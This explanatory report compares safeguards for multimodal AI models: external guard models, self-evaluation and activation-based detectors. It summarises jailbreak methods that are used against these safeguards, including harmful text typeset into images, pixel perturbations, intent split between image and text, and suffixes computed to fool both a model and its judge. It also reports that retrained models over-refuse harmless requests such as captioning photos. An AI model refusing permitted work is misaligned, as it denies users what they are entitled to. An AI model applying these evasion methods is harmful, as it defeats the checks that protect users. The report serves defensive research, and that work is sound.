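# External detectors and self-evaluation as safeguards for multimodal AI models: how robust each is under attack

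## What a safeguard for a multimodal model checks

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes images, sound or video as well as text, and usually answers in text. Examples include assistants that can read a photographed letter and voice assistants that work directly on speech. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. That training can fail, either by accident or because somebody has built an input to get around it (a jailbreak). Developers can therefore add a safeguard, a step that checks whether a request or an answer is unsafe and blocks it if so.

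In this report, the protected model is the model that answers the user, and the checker is whatever makes the safety decision. The checker can be a separate program, the protected model itself when someone asks it for a verdict, or a method that reads the protected model's internal numbers while it runs. Which of these holds up against a determined attacker is still an open question, and the answer depends largely on what each can examine.

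### From a picture to an answer

Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a typical layout. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes three modules: a vision encoder, a small network called the "merger" (a projector in other designs), and a language model. The encoder turns patches of the image into vectors, lists of numbers that represent what each patch contains. The merger compresses each 2×2 block of those vectors into one visual token, a vector of the same length as the ones the language model uses internally.

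*A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, the image vectors go into the language model's context like the vector of any other token (a word or a piece of one). The language model then writes its answer token by token, using the picture and words together. Qwen3.5-Omni handles sound in much the same way. Its audio encoder produces one vector for roughly every 160 milliseconds of sound, and the model handles text, audio, images and video as a single sequence, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026).

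Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey, write the process in symbols:

$$Z_i = E_i(X_i), \qquad Z_{\text{joint}} = f_{\text{fuse}}(Z_1,\dots,Z_n), \qquad Y = g(Z_{\text{joint}})$$

Each input $X_i$ (the image or the text) goes through its own encoder $E_i$, a fusion step combines the results, and a decoder $g$ produces the answer $Y$. A safeguard can check the inputs, the model's intermediate activations, or the answer.

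### Why refusals learned from text do not always carry over

Developers connect a multimodal model's vision encoder to its language model through a projection layer, but they usually do the safety training on text, so the language model has mostly learned from text when to refuse. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of multimodal attacks and defences, identifies this as the basic weakness.

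In the first phase of Qwen3-VL's training, the Qwen Team trained only the merger, which connects the vision encoder to the language model, and kept everything else frozen. They used about 67 billion tokens of captioned images, visual knowledge and text-recognition data. This training teaches the merger to represent images in a form the language model can describe, but captions do little to make it represent a picture of a dangerous request like the requests the language model has learned to refuse. Later phases train all the parts together, which carries another risk. Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* that fine-tuning a language model to handle images can weaken its existing refusals, especially when the fine-tuning updates more of its parameters.

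*Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) measured the mismatch. It identified the region of the model's internal space spanned by unsafe keywords from six risk categories, then tracked how close the visual tokens of ready-made jailbreak images came to that region at each layer. In Qwen2-VL, the visual tokens of successful jailbreaks stayed consistently further from the region than those of failed ones. This is only a correlation, but it is what you would expect if the model doesn't fully recognize the harm in the picture.

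*Safe in Its Own Words* (Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest figures on the size of the gap. The study tested LLaVA-CoT, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, by starting each prompt with a short warning that the request was harmful and an instruction to refuse it. When the harmful request was in plain text, this reduced the attack success rate (ASR, the share of attempts that end in harmful output) from 55.6% to 0%. When the same request was rendered inside an image, the ASR fell only from 70.1% to 51.5%. The attack needs no access to the model's weights and has no limit on pixel changes, since the whole image is made to carry the request. However, the text condition had no image, and LLaVA-CoT does not use its multimodal thinking mode without one, so some of the difference may come from that.

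The evidence for audio is more mixed. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) says that most audio models, like image models, inherit their safety training from text. But in *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight model variants matched written and spoken requests and found that they refused plainly harmful requests almost as often in speech as in text. Gemini-3-Pro even refused more often in clean audio (92.1%) than in English text (82.5%).

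Audio models often miss a risk when the words are harmless and only the sound reveals it. In one test item, a child's voice asks about using a power drill. GPT-4o-Audio answered every item of this kind as though an adult had asked. The best audio model noticed the child and adjusted its answer in 49.3% of cases, while the safest of three text models, given the same words plus a written note that the speaker was a child, did so in 92.5%. Yet frontier models could usually identify the cue when Wang and colleagues asked about it directly. A checker that asks directly may therefore recover information that the model had while answering but did not use.

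The size of the gap also depends on the connecting module. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) compares AF3, whose projector maps audio into a narrow region far from where text-trained refusals apply, with Qwen2.5-Omni, which keeps audio and text closer together. Further training on harmless spoken questions weakened refusals more in AF3. In Qwen2.5-Omni, training on the same questions as text weakened refusals more, on average, than training on the spoken versions.

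### One request, followed through

*Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of why it matters where the check is placed. A user sends a picture of several objects with the text "how do I buy this". Suppose one of the objects is illegal to sell.

An input check decides whether to block a request before the model answers. If it reads only the text, it cannot catch the request, because the sentence is innocent. If it also takes the picture, it sees the illegal object but still cannot tell which object "this" is, so blocking the request may turn away someone who wanted the lamp. The equivalent mistake for speech is to check only a transcript. The child with the drill would pass such a check, because transcription discards tone and background sound, as Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *GuardReasoner-Omni*.

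A checker can read the model's internal vectors after those for the picture and the words have begun to mix, but before the model starts its answer. By then the model may already have identified an object in the picture, but the checker can find only what the model has worked out. If *Risk Awareness Injection* is right about visual tokens, a detector that looks for closeness to unsafe concepts will have the weakest signal in the jailbreaks that succeed.

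An output check looks at the answer, and the ambiguity has mostly gone by then: the answer either explains how to buy the lamp or it doesn't. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) makes the general point that attacks through pictures still surface as harmful text, which a classifier can score. (Not always by itself, of course. "The second one, from any hardware shop" means little without the picture.)

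On Meta's internal test set, Chi and colleagues' checker caught 62.3% of unsafe requests and 91.6% of unsafe answers. Its false alarm rate was 5.2% for requests and 1.6% for answers. They attribute the difference to this kind of ambiguity and recommend checking the output when it is unclear whether a request is safe.

### Three kinds of checker

An **external detector** is a separate module, with its own weights or rules, that decides whether an input or output is unsafe. The most common kind is a guard model, a language or vision-language model trained to label content safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision, for example, receives a numbered list of hazard categories, the conversation with its image, and an instruction to classify either the user's message or the model's reply. It returns "safe", or "unsafe" with the categories violated. Other external detectors work differently. CIDER,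 one of the defences that Jia and colleagues tested, measures shifts in the similarity between image and text.

**Self-evaluation** means asking the protected model, or another copy of it, whether an input or its own answer is harmful. In ECSO, which is in the same benchmark, the model moderates itself and then handles the query again as text only. A model can recognise a harmful input that it fails to refuse. Wang and colleagues sent Gemini-3-Flash English text jailbreaks, with no access to its weights and no limit on how far the wording could depart from a plain request. The model labelled 78.4% of them unsafe when asked to classify them and refused 17.4% when asked to respond.

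An **activation-based detector** uses the protected model's activations, which are its internal numerical states, instead of its text. HiddenDetect computes the cosine similarity between a hidden state $h$, the model's vector at some layer, and a fixed vector $r$ that represents refusal. This score, $h \cdot r / (\lVert h \rVert \lVert r \rVert)$, is near 1 when the two vectors point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. The method needs no extra training, but it needs access to the model's internals, so a company that uses a closed model through an API cannot run it.

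The line between external detectors and self-evaluation is not always clear. Chi and colleagues made Llama Guard 3 Vision by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. When it guards Llama 3.2 Vision, it counts as an external detector because it has its own weights. But the two models share a vision encoder design and much of their training, so they may also share blind spots.

The same general model, with unchanged weights, can serve as an external detector or perform self-evaluation, depending on which model it moderates. Zhu and colleagues tested Qwen3-Omni, an ordinary multimodal assistant, as a moderator. This is external detection when it moderates a different model and self-evaluation when it moderates a second copy of itself. Their comparison also includes SafeLLaVA and SafeQwen, which answer the user and classify the request within one model. Jia and colleagues instead divide defences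 into off-model and on-model, which puts ECSO in the same group as the guard models.

### What attackers send

Some attacks put the harmful content openly in the image, as written words or as a scene, and keep the typed text harmless. This works on models that read text in images well but learned to refuse mainly from typed text. A person looking at the image can see the harmful content, and a checker that reads images has a fair chance of detecting it.

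An adversarial perturbation is a small computed change to an image or sound that alters a model's decision. Researchers cap its size with a perturbation budget, which Jain and colleagues write as $\lVert \delta_i \rVert_p \le \epsilon_i$, meaning that the change $\delta_i$ to input $i$, measured by $p$, may not exceed $\epsilon_i$. For images, the measure is often the largest change to any single pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each one change by at most 8, which is hard to notice, while 255/255 sets no limit. Images suit this kind of attack better than text because, as Ye and colleagues note, they have many pixel values that vary almost continuously, whereas text can change only from one token to another. A perturbation can target the protected model, the checker, or both.

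A third approach splits the harmful intent between the image and the text, so that each looks innocent alone and only the combination is harmful. The shopping question above has the same structure, though without malicious intent. A checker that examines the text and the image separately will miss the harm, however well it checks each one.

### What attackers can get at

Ye and colleagues define white-box and black-box attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the inputs $x$ and outputs $y$, the parameters $\theta$ (the model's weights), the architecture and the gradients, and can use the gradients to compute which changes to the input push the model's decision the desired way. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see results, which gives them pairs $(x, f_\theta(x))$. Gray-box access lies between the two, and is common with multimodal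 models because a closed product may contain a vision encoder that anyone can download. Attackers without the weights can also build an attack against a model they do have and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target.

Jain and colleagues tabulated 65 works on attacks and vulnerabilities. Of these, 36 assumed black-box access, 16 white-box, 4 gray-box, and 9 a mix of access levels. Fifty-eight of the works involve images or video, and only 9 involve audio.

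A guarded system has at least two targets, and an attacker's access to each must be described separately. The protected model may be closed while its guard model is free to download. Chi and colleagues assume full white-box access to Llama Guard 3 Vision because its weights are public. In their tests, they also gave the attacker the unsafe answer that the guard model was about to judge, which a real attacker would often never see because the guard model blocks it. This makes the test harsh, though an adaptive attack, one designed around the defence, needs at least some of this knowledge.

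### Counting hits and misses

Suppose an input check handles 1,000 requests, of which 100 are jailbreak attempts and 900 are harmless. The counts here are invented.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe requests | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of unsafe items the checker catches, here 80/100 or 80%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe items it wrongly flags, 45/900 or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe, 80/125 or 64%. Many papers combine precision (P) and recall (R) into an F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is 0.71 here.

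The table is not enough to calculate the ASR, because the protected model may still refuse some of the 20 attempts that got past the checker. If it refuses 12, harmful output reaches the user 8 times and the ASR is 8%. A 20% miss rate in one paper and an 8% ASR in another could therefore describe the same system.

Recall alone is easy to inflate, since a checker that flags everything scores 100%. When Chi and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as an input check, it caught 94.3% of unsafe requests, well above their own model's figure, but wrongly flagged 68.1% of the safe ones. It sometimes declined to classify a request, and they counted that as "unsafe", which raises both rates. Metric definitions also vary. Wang and colleagues compute attack success rate (ASR) on the model's own responses, without a checker. Their test of whether models recognise explicitly harmful content contains only unsafe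 items, so its accuracy is simply recall and can be inflated in the same way.

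## The case for a separate detector

A developer who finds that a multimodal model answers dangerous requests can retrain the model to refuse them, or leave it unchanged and add an external detector. Supporters of detectors often begin with the drawbacks of retraining.

In *MLLM-Protector*, Pi, Han and colleagues (2024) first tried fine-tuning LLaVA-7B, an open vision-language model, on about 60,000 image-text pairs that matched harmful questions with harmless answers. They then tested it on MM-SafetyBench, a set of ready-made harmful questions with matching images. Attacks of this kind need no access to the model's weights, and the images can show anything. When the images contained the key words of the question, the average attack success rate (ASR) went from 61.1% before fine-tuning to 63.6% after, so the training had not helped. The model's score on GQA, a general test of questions about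 images, also fell from 62.0 to 49.2, whereas the original model with a separate detector scored 60.8.

Other attempts at retraining have gone better. In *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) cite a fine-tuning method that cut the ASR of LLaVA-1.5-7B on FigStep from 90.4% to 0%. FigStep is a ready-made benchmark of images containing written harmful instructions, and it likewise needs no access to the weights. But they also found that models retrained this way often refuse harmless requests, such as describing an ordinary photo. So retraining can work on a benchmark, and the better argument for detectors is that retraining has side effects.

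Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) argue in *OMNIGUARD* that developers who rely on retraining a model must pay to retrain it again whenever a new problem turns up. A detector has one job and is often much smaller than the model it guards, so its developer can update it without changing the model. Different services can also use different detectors. Pi and colleagues give the example of advice about sex, which a medical service should allow and a children's service should not. Many detectors need only the request or the answer, so a company can use one with a closed model, where it could not run HiddenDetect.

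A separate detector also makes attacks harder because, as Chi and colleagues point out, a jailbreak has to get past the detector and the model's own refusals at the same time. Suppose an attack beats the model in 50% of attempts and the detector in 10%. If the two fail independently, harmful output reaches the user 5% of the time. If every input that beats the detector also beats the model, harmful output gets through 10% of the time, and the model's refusals add no protection. The benefit therefore depends on how different the detector is from the model, which varies a good deal among the designs below.

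### Judging the answer alone

MLLM-Protector is an early and simple design. Pi and colleagues reasoned that recognising a harmful answer is much easier than writing a good one, so a small model should be able to recognise them. They took OpenLLaMA-3B, a text-only language model, and replaced its last layer, which normally scores possible next words, with one that outputs a single number.

Their training data gives each of $N$ questions one acceptable answer and one unacceptable answer. ChatGPT wrote some of these, and others came from an existing dataset. The team also added ordinary conversations about images, labelled harmless, so that the detector would not react to normal use. Let $h$ be 1 for a harmless answer and 0 for a harmful one, and let $\phi(a)$ be the detector's estimate that answer $a$ is harmless. Training minimises the binary cross-entropy:

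$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{2N}\left[h^i \log \phi(a^i) + (1-h^i)\log\left(1-\phi(a^i)\right)\right]$$

Confident mistakes add the most to the loss. A harmful answer that scores 0.1 adds about 0.1, while one that scores 0.9 adds about 2.3.

The formula contains the answer $a$ but neither the question nor the image. An image built to mislead the protected model can therefore affect this detector only through the words of the answer, so the detector is about as separate from the model as a checker can be. But it can miss answers that are harmful only in the context of the question or image.

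If the detector flags an answer, a second model, the "detoxifier", rewrites it. Pi and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B for this, giving it the question and the unacceptable answer as input and the acceptable answer as the target. They preferred rewriting to a stock refusal because a rewritten answer still relates to the question.

Against attacks that were not aimed at the detector, the two parts together cut LLaVA-7B's average ASR from 38.0% to 8.1% on MM-SafetyBench and from 79.3% to 6.3% on FigStep. In one MM-SafetyBench category, pornography requests that combined a generated picture with written key words, the ASR fell only from 53.2% to 42.2%.

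The comparison of detector sizes largely supports the claim that detection is easy. A detector built on GPT-2, with 0.12 billion parameters, classified 89.9% of answers correctly on the image-related data, and one built on LLaMA-7B, nearly 60 times larger, reached 93.4%. The 3B version caught 99.9% of the harmful answers but wrongly flagged about 15% of the harmless ones. A false alarm matters less here than in a system that blocks flagged answers, because the user still gets a rewritten answer.

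### Giving the detector a policy to apply

MLLM-Protector's definition of harm is fixed in its weights, so a service with different rules would have to train another detector, whereas Llama Guard 3 Vision takes its rules as part of the input, in the numbered list of hazard categories described earlier.

Meta's list has 13 categories from MLCommons, an industry body that publishes AI benchmarks. They range from violent crime and indiscriminate weapons to defamation, specialised advice and false information about voting. Chi and colleagues extended the privacy category to images. If a user asks who is in a photo and the model tries to name the person, the answer counts as unsafe, even if the name is wrong.

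To build the guard model, the team collected prompts and matching images from people, then used Meta's Llama models to write harmless and harmful answers, with jailbreak techniques to get the harmful ones. Human annotators or Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger language model, labelled each example. This produced 22,500 examples for checking requests and 40,034 for checking answers, including text-only examples paired with dummy images. The team then fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision on this data for 3,600 steps.

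The team taught the model to use the list of categories it receives by removing a random number of categories that a training example did not violate and shuffling the numbering of the rest. A model that had only memorised "category 9 means weapons" would get such examples wrong. This training should let an operator delete a category that does not apply to its service. It gives less reason to think the model can apply a category the operator has invented, and the published scores all use the standard 13 categories.

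The guard model's F1 score for classifying answers ranges from 0.995 for indiscriminate weapons to 0.698 for child exploitation. Chi and colleagues warn that judging content about defamation, intellectual property and elections can require up-to-date facts that the model does not have. The model works best in English and accepts only one image at a time.

Training a detector for one task can also leave it useless for a closely related one. When Zhu and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 Vision on three benchmarks of images without any conversation, it labelled every image safe. Its F1 score was therefore zero, although its accuracy on one benchmark was 75% because three quarters of those images were safe. Meta had said the model was not meant for this, but an operator who assumed from "Vision" in the name that it moderated images would have had no protection.

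### Detectors that write out their reasons

OmniGuard, from December 2025, is a single guard model meant to cover text, images, video and audio. Its developers were especially interested in harm that appears only when inputs are combined. In one of their examples, the text "I want to fly" comes with a picture of a person standing on a rooftop. Each is innocent, but together they suggest suicide. The developers argued that a detector trained only to output "safe" or "unsafe" would learn surface patterns and miss such cases.

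They gathered more than 210,000 examples from existing safety datasets, each with a label and, if unsafe, the categories it violated. Large "teacher" models then wrote a critique of each example, explaining the label they had been given. The teachers were gpt-oss-120b for text, Qwen3-VL-235B for images and video, and Kimi-Audio-7B for sound. Finally, the team fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, to produce the label, the categories and the critique. The training loss adds up the errors on all three:

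$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{cat}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{critique}}$$

They also trained a version of the 7B model on labels alone, which shows where the improvement comes from. The figures are average F1 scores in percent.

| Input | Before training | Labels only | Labels and critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 66.6 | 75.7 | 77.2 |
| Images | 56.3 | 74.0 | 75.2 |
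| Video | 66.5 | 79.8 | 81.4 |
| Audio | 54.8 | 63.7 | 65.8 |

Most of the gain comes from simply training on the task, and the critiques add one or two points. This is good evidence that specialised training helps. The 7B guard model scored about the same on text as Qwen3-235B, a general model more than 30 times its size. Some of the gain must come from familiarity, since many of the test sets come from the same collections as the training data. But F1 also rose from 70.0% to 81.1% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, which the team had kept out of training.

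The critiques mattered more for mixed inputs. Training on labels alone lowered the model's accuracy on the video-text and audio-text benchmarks, while adding critiques raised it on both. The reason is unclear. The output format lists the verdict first and the explanation last, and a language model that writes in that order cannot use the explanation to reach the verdict. If OmniGuard works this way, the benefit comes from what the model learned in training rather than from reasoning about each input before giving a verdict.

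GuardReasoner-Omni (February 2026, since revised) does put the reasoning first. Zhu and colleagues, a different team, started from the same two Qwen2.5-Omni models and 181,000 examples. Teacher models wrote step-by-step reasoning for each example. A judge model checked whether the steps supported the correct label and covered everything harmful in the input, and the teacher revised any reasoning that failed. The team dropped examples that still failed after three attempts.

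Training had two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning taught the model to write its reasoning and then judge both the user's request and the assistant's answer. For the second, the team ran the resulting model eight times on each training example and kept only those it got right on some runs and wrong on others. They used these borderline cases for reinforcement learning, with the reward

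$$R = \mathbb{I}_{\text{fmt}} \cdot (R_{\text{acc}} - R_{\text{con}})$$

Here $\mathbb{I}_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 if the output has the right format and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{acc}}$ gives half a point for each correct verdict. The penalty $R_{\text{con}}$ applies only when both verdicts are correct and the output is longer than 250 tokens. It is at most 0.4, so a long output with two correct verdicts still scores higher than a short one with only one. For the 7B model, this stage added about one point of F1 and cut the average output from 280 tokens to 177.

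The new 7B model's average F1 was 86.4% for requests and 72.9% for answers. Qwen3-Omni, a general assistant tested as a moderator, scored 62.8% and 66.2%. The largest gain was on requests with images, where the new model averaged 92.4% and GuardReasoner-VL, an earlier guard model from the same line, averaged 76.1%. However, nearly half the weight in that average comes from one dataset, SPA-VL, which also supplied training data. The new model scored 99.6% on it. On two of the three image-only benchmarks, the new model was within three points of the older one. Better evidence of improvement comes from HoliSafe, an image-and-text benchmark that is not among the training sources, where the new model scored 92.6% and the older one 74.4%.

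Covering every kind of input also has drawbacks. The best text-only guard model in the comparison scored 78.8% on written answers, about four points more than GuardReasoner-Omni-7B. OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni both have F1 scores below 46% on MuTox, a dataset of toxic speech.

### Learning from harmless inputs

All of these detectors learn from examples of harm, and attackers keep inventing new kinds. *SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) describes a detector meant to avoid that problem. It sits in front of the model, learns what normal pairs of images and text look like, and flags inputs that differ from them. "Self" refers to self-supervised learning, in which the training program makes its own labels, not to self-evaluation by the protected model.

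SelfGuard first encodes the image and text with CLIP, a widely used pair of encoders that represents both in the same vector space, and then computes three signals. For training, the team needed only 239 harmless image-text pairs, which they altered automatically to produce examples of each kind of abnormality.

- **Mismatch between image and text.** The program swaps in a question from another pair, replaces the objects that the question names, or covers part of the image. A small classifier learns to tell these altered pairs from the originals.
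- **Harmful concepts.** SelfGuard compares the input with a stored list of harmful concepts. In harmless inputs, the similarity should be spread thinly over the list. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, learns to reproduce such patterns, and a large error in the rebuilt version suggests that something is wrong.
- **Manipulative format.** The program makes harmless rewordings of an input and also versions with a misleading template. Training pulls the rewordings towards the original in vector space and pushes the templated versions away.

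SelfGuard computes a score $E$ as a weighted sum of the three and flags the input if $E$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The claim that it learns from harmless data alone is slightly too strong, because somebody has to write the list of concepts. On MM-SafetyBench, the concept signal alone had an AUROC of 0.736 with one category on the list and 0.914 with 13.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The full detector reached an AUROC of 0.977 on MM-SafetyBench, 0.982 on FigStep and 0.977 on JailBreakV-28K, another collection of ready-made jailbreaks. No single signal exceeded 0.92 on any of them. The attackers in these tests could not access the detector but could change the image without limit.

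A detector could get such high scores just by detecting typeset text, because many of the harmful inputs had text typeset in the image, while the harmless ones were ordinary questions about pictures. To test for this, Jing and colleagues typeset harmless questions in the same style. SelfGuard still had an AUROC of 0.998, while JailDAM, an earlier detector that also relies on a list of harmful concepts, had an AUROC of 0.545, close to guessing. SelfGuard did less well (0.854) on SIUO, a benchmark in which a safe image and a safe text combine into something unsafe.

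The team also tested images with adversarial perturbations, an attack that needs white-box access to the target vision-language model. SelfGuard's AUROC was 0.999 when each pixel could change by up to 16/255, 0.964 at 32/255, 0.983 at 64/255 and 0.996 with no limit. These detection scores do not measure how often harmful output would have reached a user.

The test shows that images built to mislead one model look abnormal to a different one, which supports using a separate detector. But nobody had optimised those images against SelfGuard itself. CLIP's weights are public, so an attacker could try to build an image that misleads the protected model and keeps the detector's score low. Jing and colleagues leave such attacks, which would adjust image and text together, to future work.

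AUROC also doesn't show how performance depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.45, SelfGuard's recall was 91.7% and its precision 94.3%. Raising the threshold to 0.50 cut recall to 68.8%. SelfGuard wrongly flagged 20.2% of harmless but unusual inputs, such as long questions or questions with instruction-like openings. This was the lowest rate among the six detectors compared.

### Keeping the picture out of the check

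If images are what mislead multimodal models, the detector could leave them out of its input. Guo and colleagues make this argument after noticing that simple attacks succeed against vision-language models on standard benchmarks, yet simple defences stop nearly all of the same attacks. They set out to explain why both attack and defence were so easy.

One study attributes the attacks' success to the image input itself. It compared the internal representations of safe and unsafe instructions in three language models and in the vision-language models built from them. The original language models separated the two clearly. The vision-language models mostly did so too when they received only text, but the separation largely disappeared when an image accompanied the text. On this view, the language model still has its safety training, but the image interferes with it. A plain language model placed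 in front of the vision-language model should therefore still recognise harmful text.

Over-caution is one of two less encouraging reasons the defences look easy. Guo and colleagues asked defended models to caption harmless photos and to answer harmless questions that came without a meaningful picture. The models refused a large share of both kinds of request.

The other reason is grading. Some studies count an attack as failed if the answer contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry", while others ask a guard model whether the answer is harmful. Guo and colleagues measured how well the two methods agree with Cohen's kappa:

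$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If two graders each call 90% of answers safe at random, they will agree 82% of the time, and $\kappa$ will be 0. For most combinations of model and dataset, the keyword method and Llama Guard had a kappa near zero or below it. To show how easily the keyword method goes wrong, the researchers told models to answer each question and then add an apology. The measured ASR on FigStep, again with ready-made inputs and no access to weights, fell almost to zero, although the models had been told to answer as usual.

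LLM-Pipeline, a proposed detector, sends the user's text to a language model such as Llama 3.1 and passes the request to the vision-language model only if the language model accepts the text. It balanced safety and helpfulness better than the retrained models it was compared with. On VLSafe, which pairs harmful text with ordinary photos, Llama 3.1-8B let through 0.7% of the harmful requests. On FigStep, it let through 26.2%, or 7.6% when given a warning that named the type of harm to look for.

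The FigStep result does not show that a detector without access to the image can handle harm in a picture. Such a detector can do well only if the typed text reveals the request or if the warning makes it refuse regardless. Pi and colleagues describe the benchmark's typed text as benign, with the harmful instruction in the image, whereas Guo and colleagues classify the text as harmful.

MM-SafetyBench is a fairer test of that, because many of its requests make sense only with the image. Without a warning, Llama 3.1-8B let through 77.7% of the requests whose key words appeared as text in the image, and the 70B version let through 87.6%. Improving the language model can't fix this, because the information never reaches it. The rooftop picture in OmniGuard's example would get through for the same reason.

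Guo and colleagues tried to fill the gap by having Qwen2-VL-7B describe each image and adding the description to the text. This cut the 8B model's figure from 77.7% to 38.3% but left the 70B model's almost unchanged, at 86.7%. The method also puts a vision model back into the check, and the detector misses anything the description leaves out. With the descriptions, another language model, Qwen2.5, was graded as letting through 79.9% of harmful requests on one part of VLGuard, a separate benchmark, up from 11.1% without them. When the researchers read its outputs, they found that it was often declining in words that the keyword grader did not count as a refusal.

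## The case for letting the model judge itself

Describing an image for a text-only checker loses information that the protected model already has. Because that model processes the image and the question together, a developer can prompt it to judge whether the request or its own answer is harmful, without building a second system that interprets images equally well.

Supporters of self-evaluation also argue that it needs no training data, because the developer only has to write a question. The judge should improve whenever the developer moves to a better model, while a guard model stays the same until somebody retrains it. Supporters also argue that recognising harm should be easier for a model than refusing under pressure.

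That last argument is the least obvious, since the same weights do both jobs. *LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023) draws on earlier work to explain the difference. A language model writes what is likely to come next, so once its answer has begun by agreeing to a request, it is likely to keep agreeing, even if the content is harmful. A second copy that receives the finished answer in a new conversation has no earlier agreement to continue and only has to say yes or no to whether the text is harmful. The *VoxSafeBench* result fits this account, since Gemini-3-Flash labelled far more jailbreaks unsafe than it refused.

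### Reading the answer back

Phute and colleagues tested the simplest version of the idea on text. They put a model's answer into a fixed question about whether it was harmful, then sent that to another instance, which did not see the user's request. They used GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each. They got the harmful answers through prompts alone, with no limit on the wording and without using the models' weights.

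When the self-evaluation question came after the text, GPT-3.5 caught 98% of its own harmful answers and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Llama 2 also caught 98% of its own harmful answers, with a false positive rate of 9%. That rate rose to 42% when the question came before the text, and Llama 2 flagged an answer about how to open a spreadsheet.

A model's skill as a judge mattered more here than whether it had written the answers. GPT-3.5 classified all of Llama 2's answers correctly, slightly better than it did on its own answers, while Llama 2 wrongly flagged 38% of GPT-3.5's harmless answers even with the better question order.

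The test was small and fairly easy. With only 50 answers, each one moves a rate by two percentage points, and the team hand-picked explicitly harmful answers from Llama 2, which removed the borderline cases. They also tried to reproduce a stronger attack, which computes a string of odd-looking text to add to the request, but the computation did not converge.

### Checking the request, the answer or both

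In *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024) successfully attacked language models by adding only a computed suffix to each of 100 harmful text requests. Computing the suffix required the weights of the protected model. They then used an evaluator, a language model with no extra training, to check the request, the answer, or both together. Checking the request takes the least compute, because the model never answers a blocked request. Checking only the answer keeps the user's text, including the suffix, from reaching the evaluator directly. Checking both gives the evaluator the most context, but it takes the most compute and exposes the evaluator to the suffix, as checking the request alone does.

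The table gives the ASR in percent for Vicuna-7B, an open model that produced harmful output in 95% of attempts without an evaluator. Dashes mark combinations without a reported result.

| Evaluator | Input only | Output only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B itself | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Llama 2 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Llama 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8 | – | 21 |
| Perspective | 16 | 60 | 37 |
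| Azure | – | 56 | 63 |
| OpenAI moderation | 85 | 86 | 83 |

Only the first row is strictly self-evaluation. In the others, a different model or a commercial moderation service acts as an external detector. Llama 2 judging itself did about as well as Vicuna. Its attack success rate fell from 45% to between 0 and 2%.

Meta made Llama Guard 2 by fine-tuning Llama 3 to recognise unsafe content. But when both models could read the request and the answer, Llama Guard 2 let through 21% of attacks and plain Llama 3 let through 1%. Brown and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning made the guard model worse at handling unnatural-looking text. OpenAI's service did poorly partly because it often misclassified the same requests even without a suffix. Its F1 score on them as an input check was only 0.18.

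The zeros in the input-only column are less impressive than they look, because the open models may have been reacting to gibberish rather than to harm. Without a suffix, the evaluators could tell harmful requests from harmless ones, with an FPR of 0 to 2%. But when Brown and colleagues attached a suffix computed against Vicuna to 100 harmless requests, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3 flagged all of them, and GPT-4 flagged 68%. Vicuna also flagged 91% of harmless requests that ended in meaningless placeholder characters. An operator might want to block gibberish anyway, but blocking it isn't evidence that the model recognized a harmful request despite the attack.

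(Something may also be wrong with those false positive figures. They have OpenAI's service flagging 69% of harmless requests with the suffix, although it missed nearly all the harmful ones with it.)

The output-only column is better evidence for the argument because the evaluator reads only what the model wrote. Under attack, Vicuna produced harmful answers in 95% of cases, but it blocked all of them when it evaluated its own output. However, the study counted any answer without a refusal phrase as harmful, the keyword method that Guo and colleagues found unreliable.

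### When the attack targets the judge too

Testing a suffix built to mislead one model gives little evidence of what happens when the attacker knows there is a judge, so Brown and colleagues computed suffixes meant to work on the protected model and the evaluator together. They describe the attacker as able only to send queries, but their method needs the weights of an open model. They left the harmful request unchanged and added only the suffix.

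Protection weakened considerably. With Vicuna as both model and judge, the ASR reached 59% when the judge was given only the request and 49% when it was given the request and the answer, compared with 95% for Vicuna without a judge. With Llama 2 in both roles, the ASR varied widely between suffixes and reached 44% at worst, compared with 45% for the original attack on Llama 2 without a judge. The ASR stayed below that of the undefended model, as Brown and colleagues conclude, but for Llama 2 the worst result was only one point lower.

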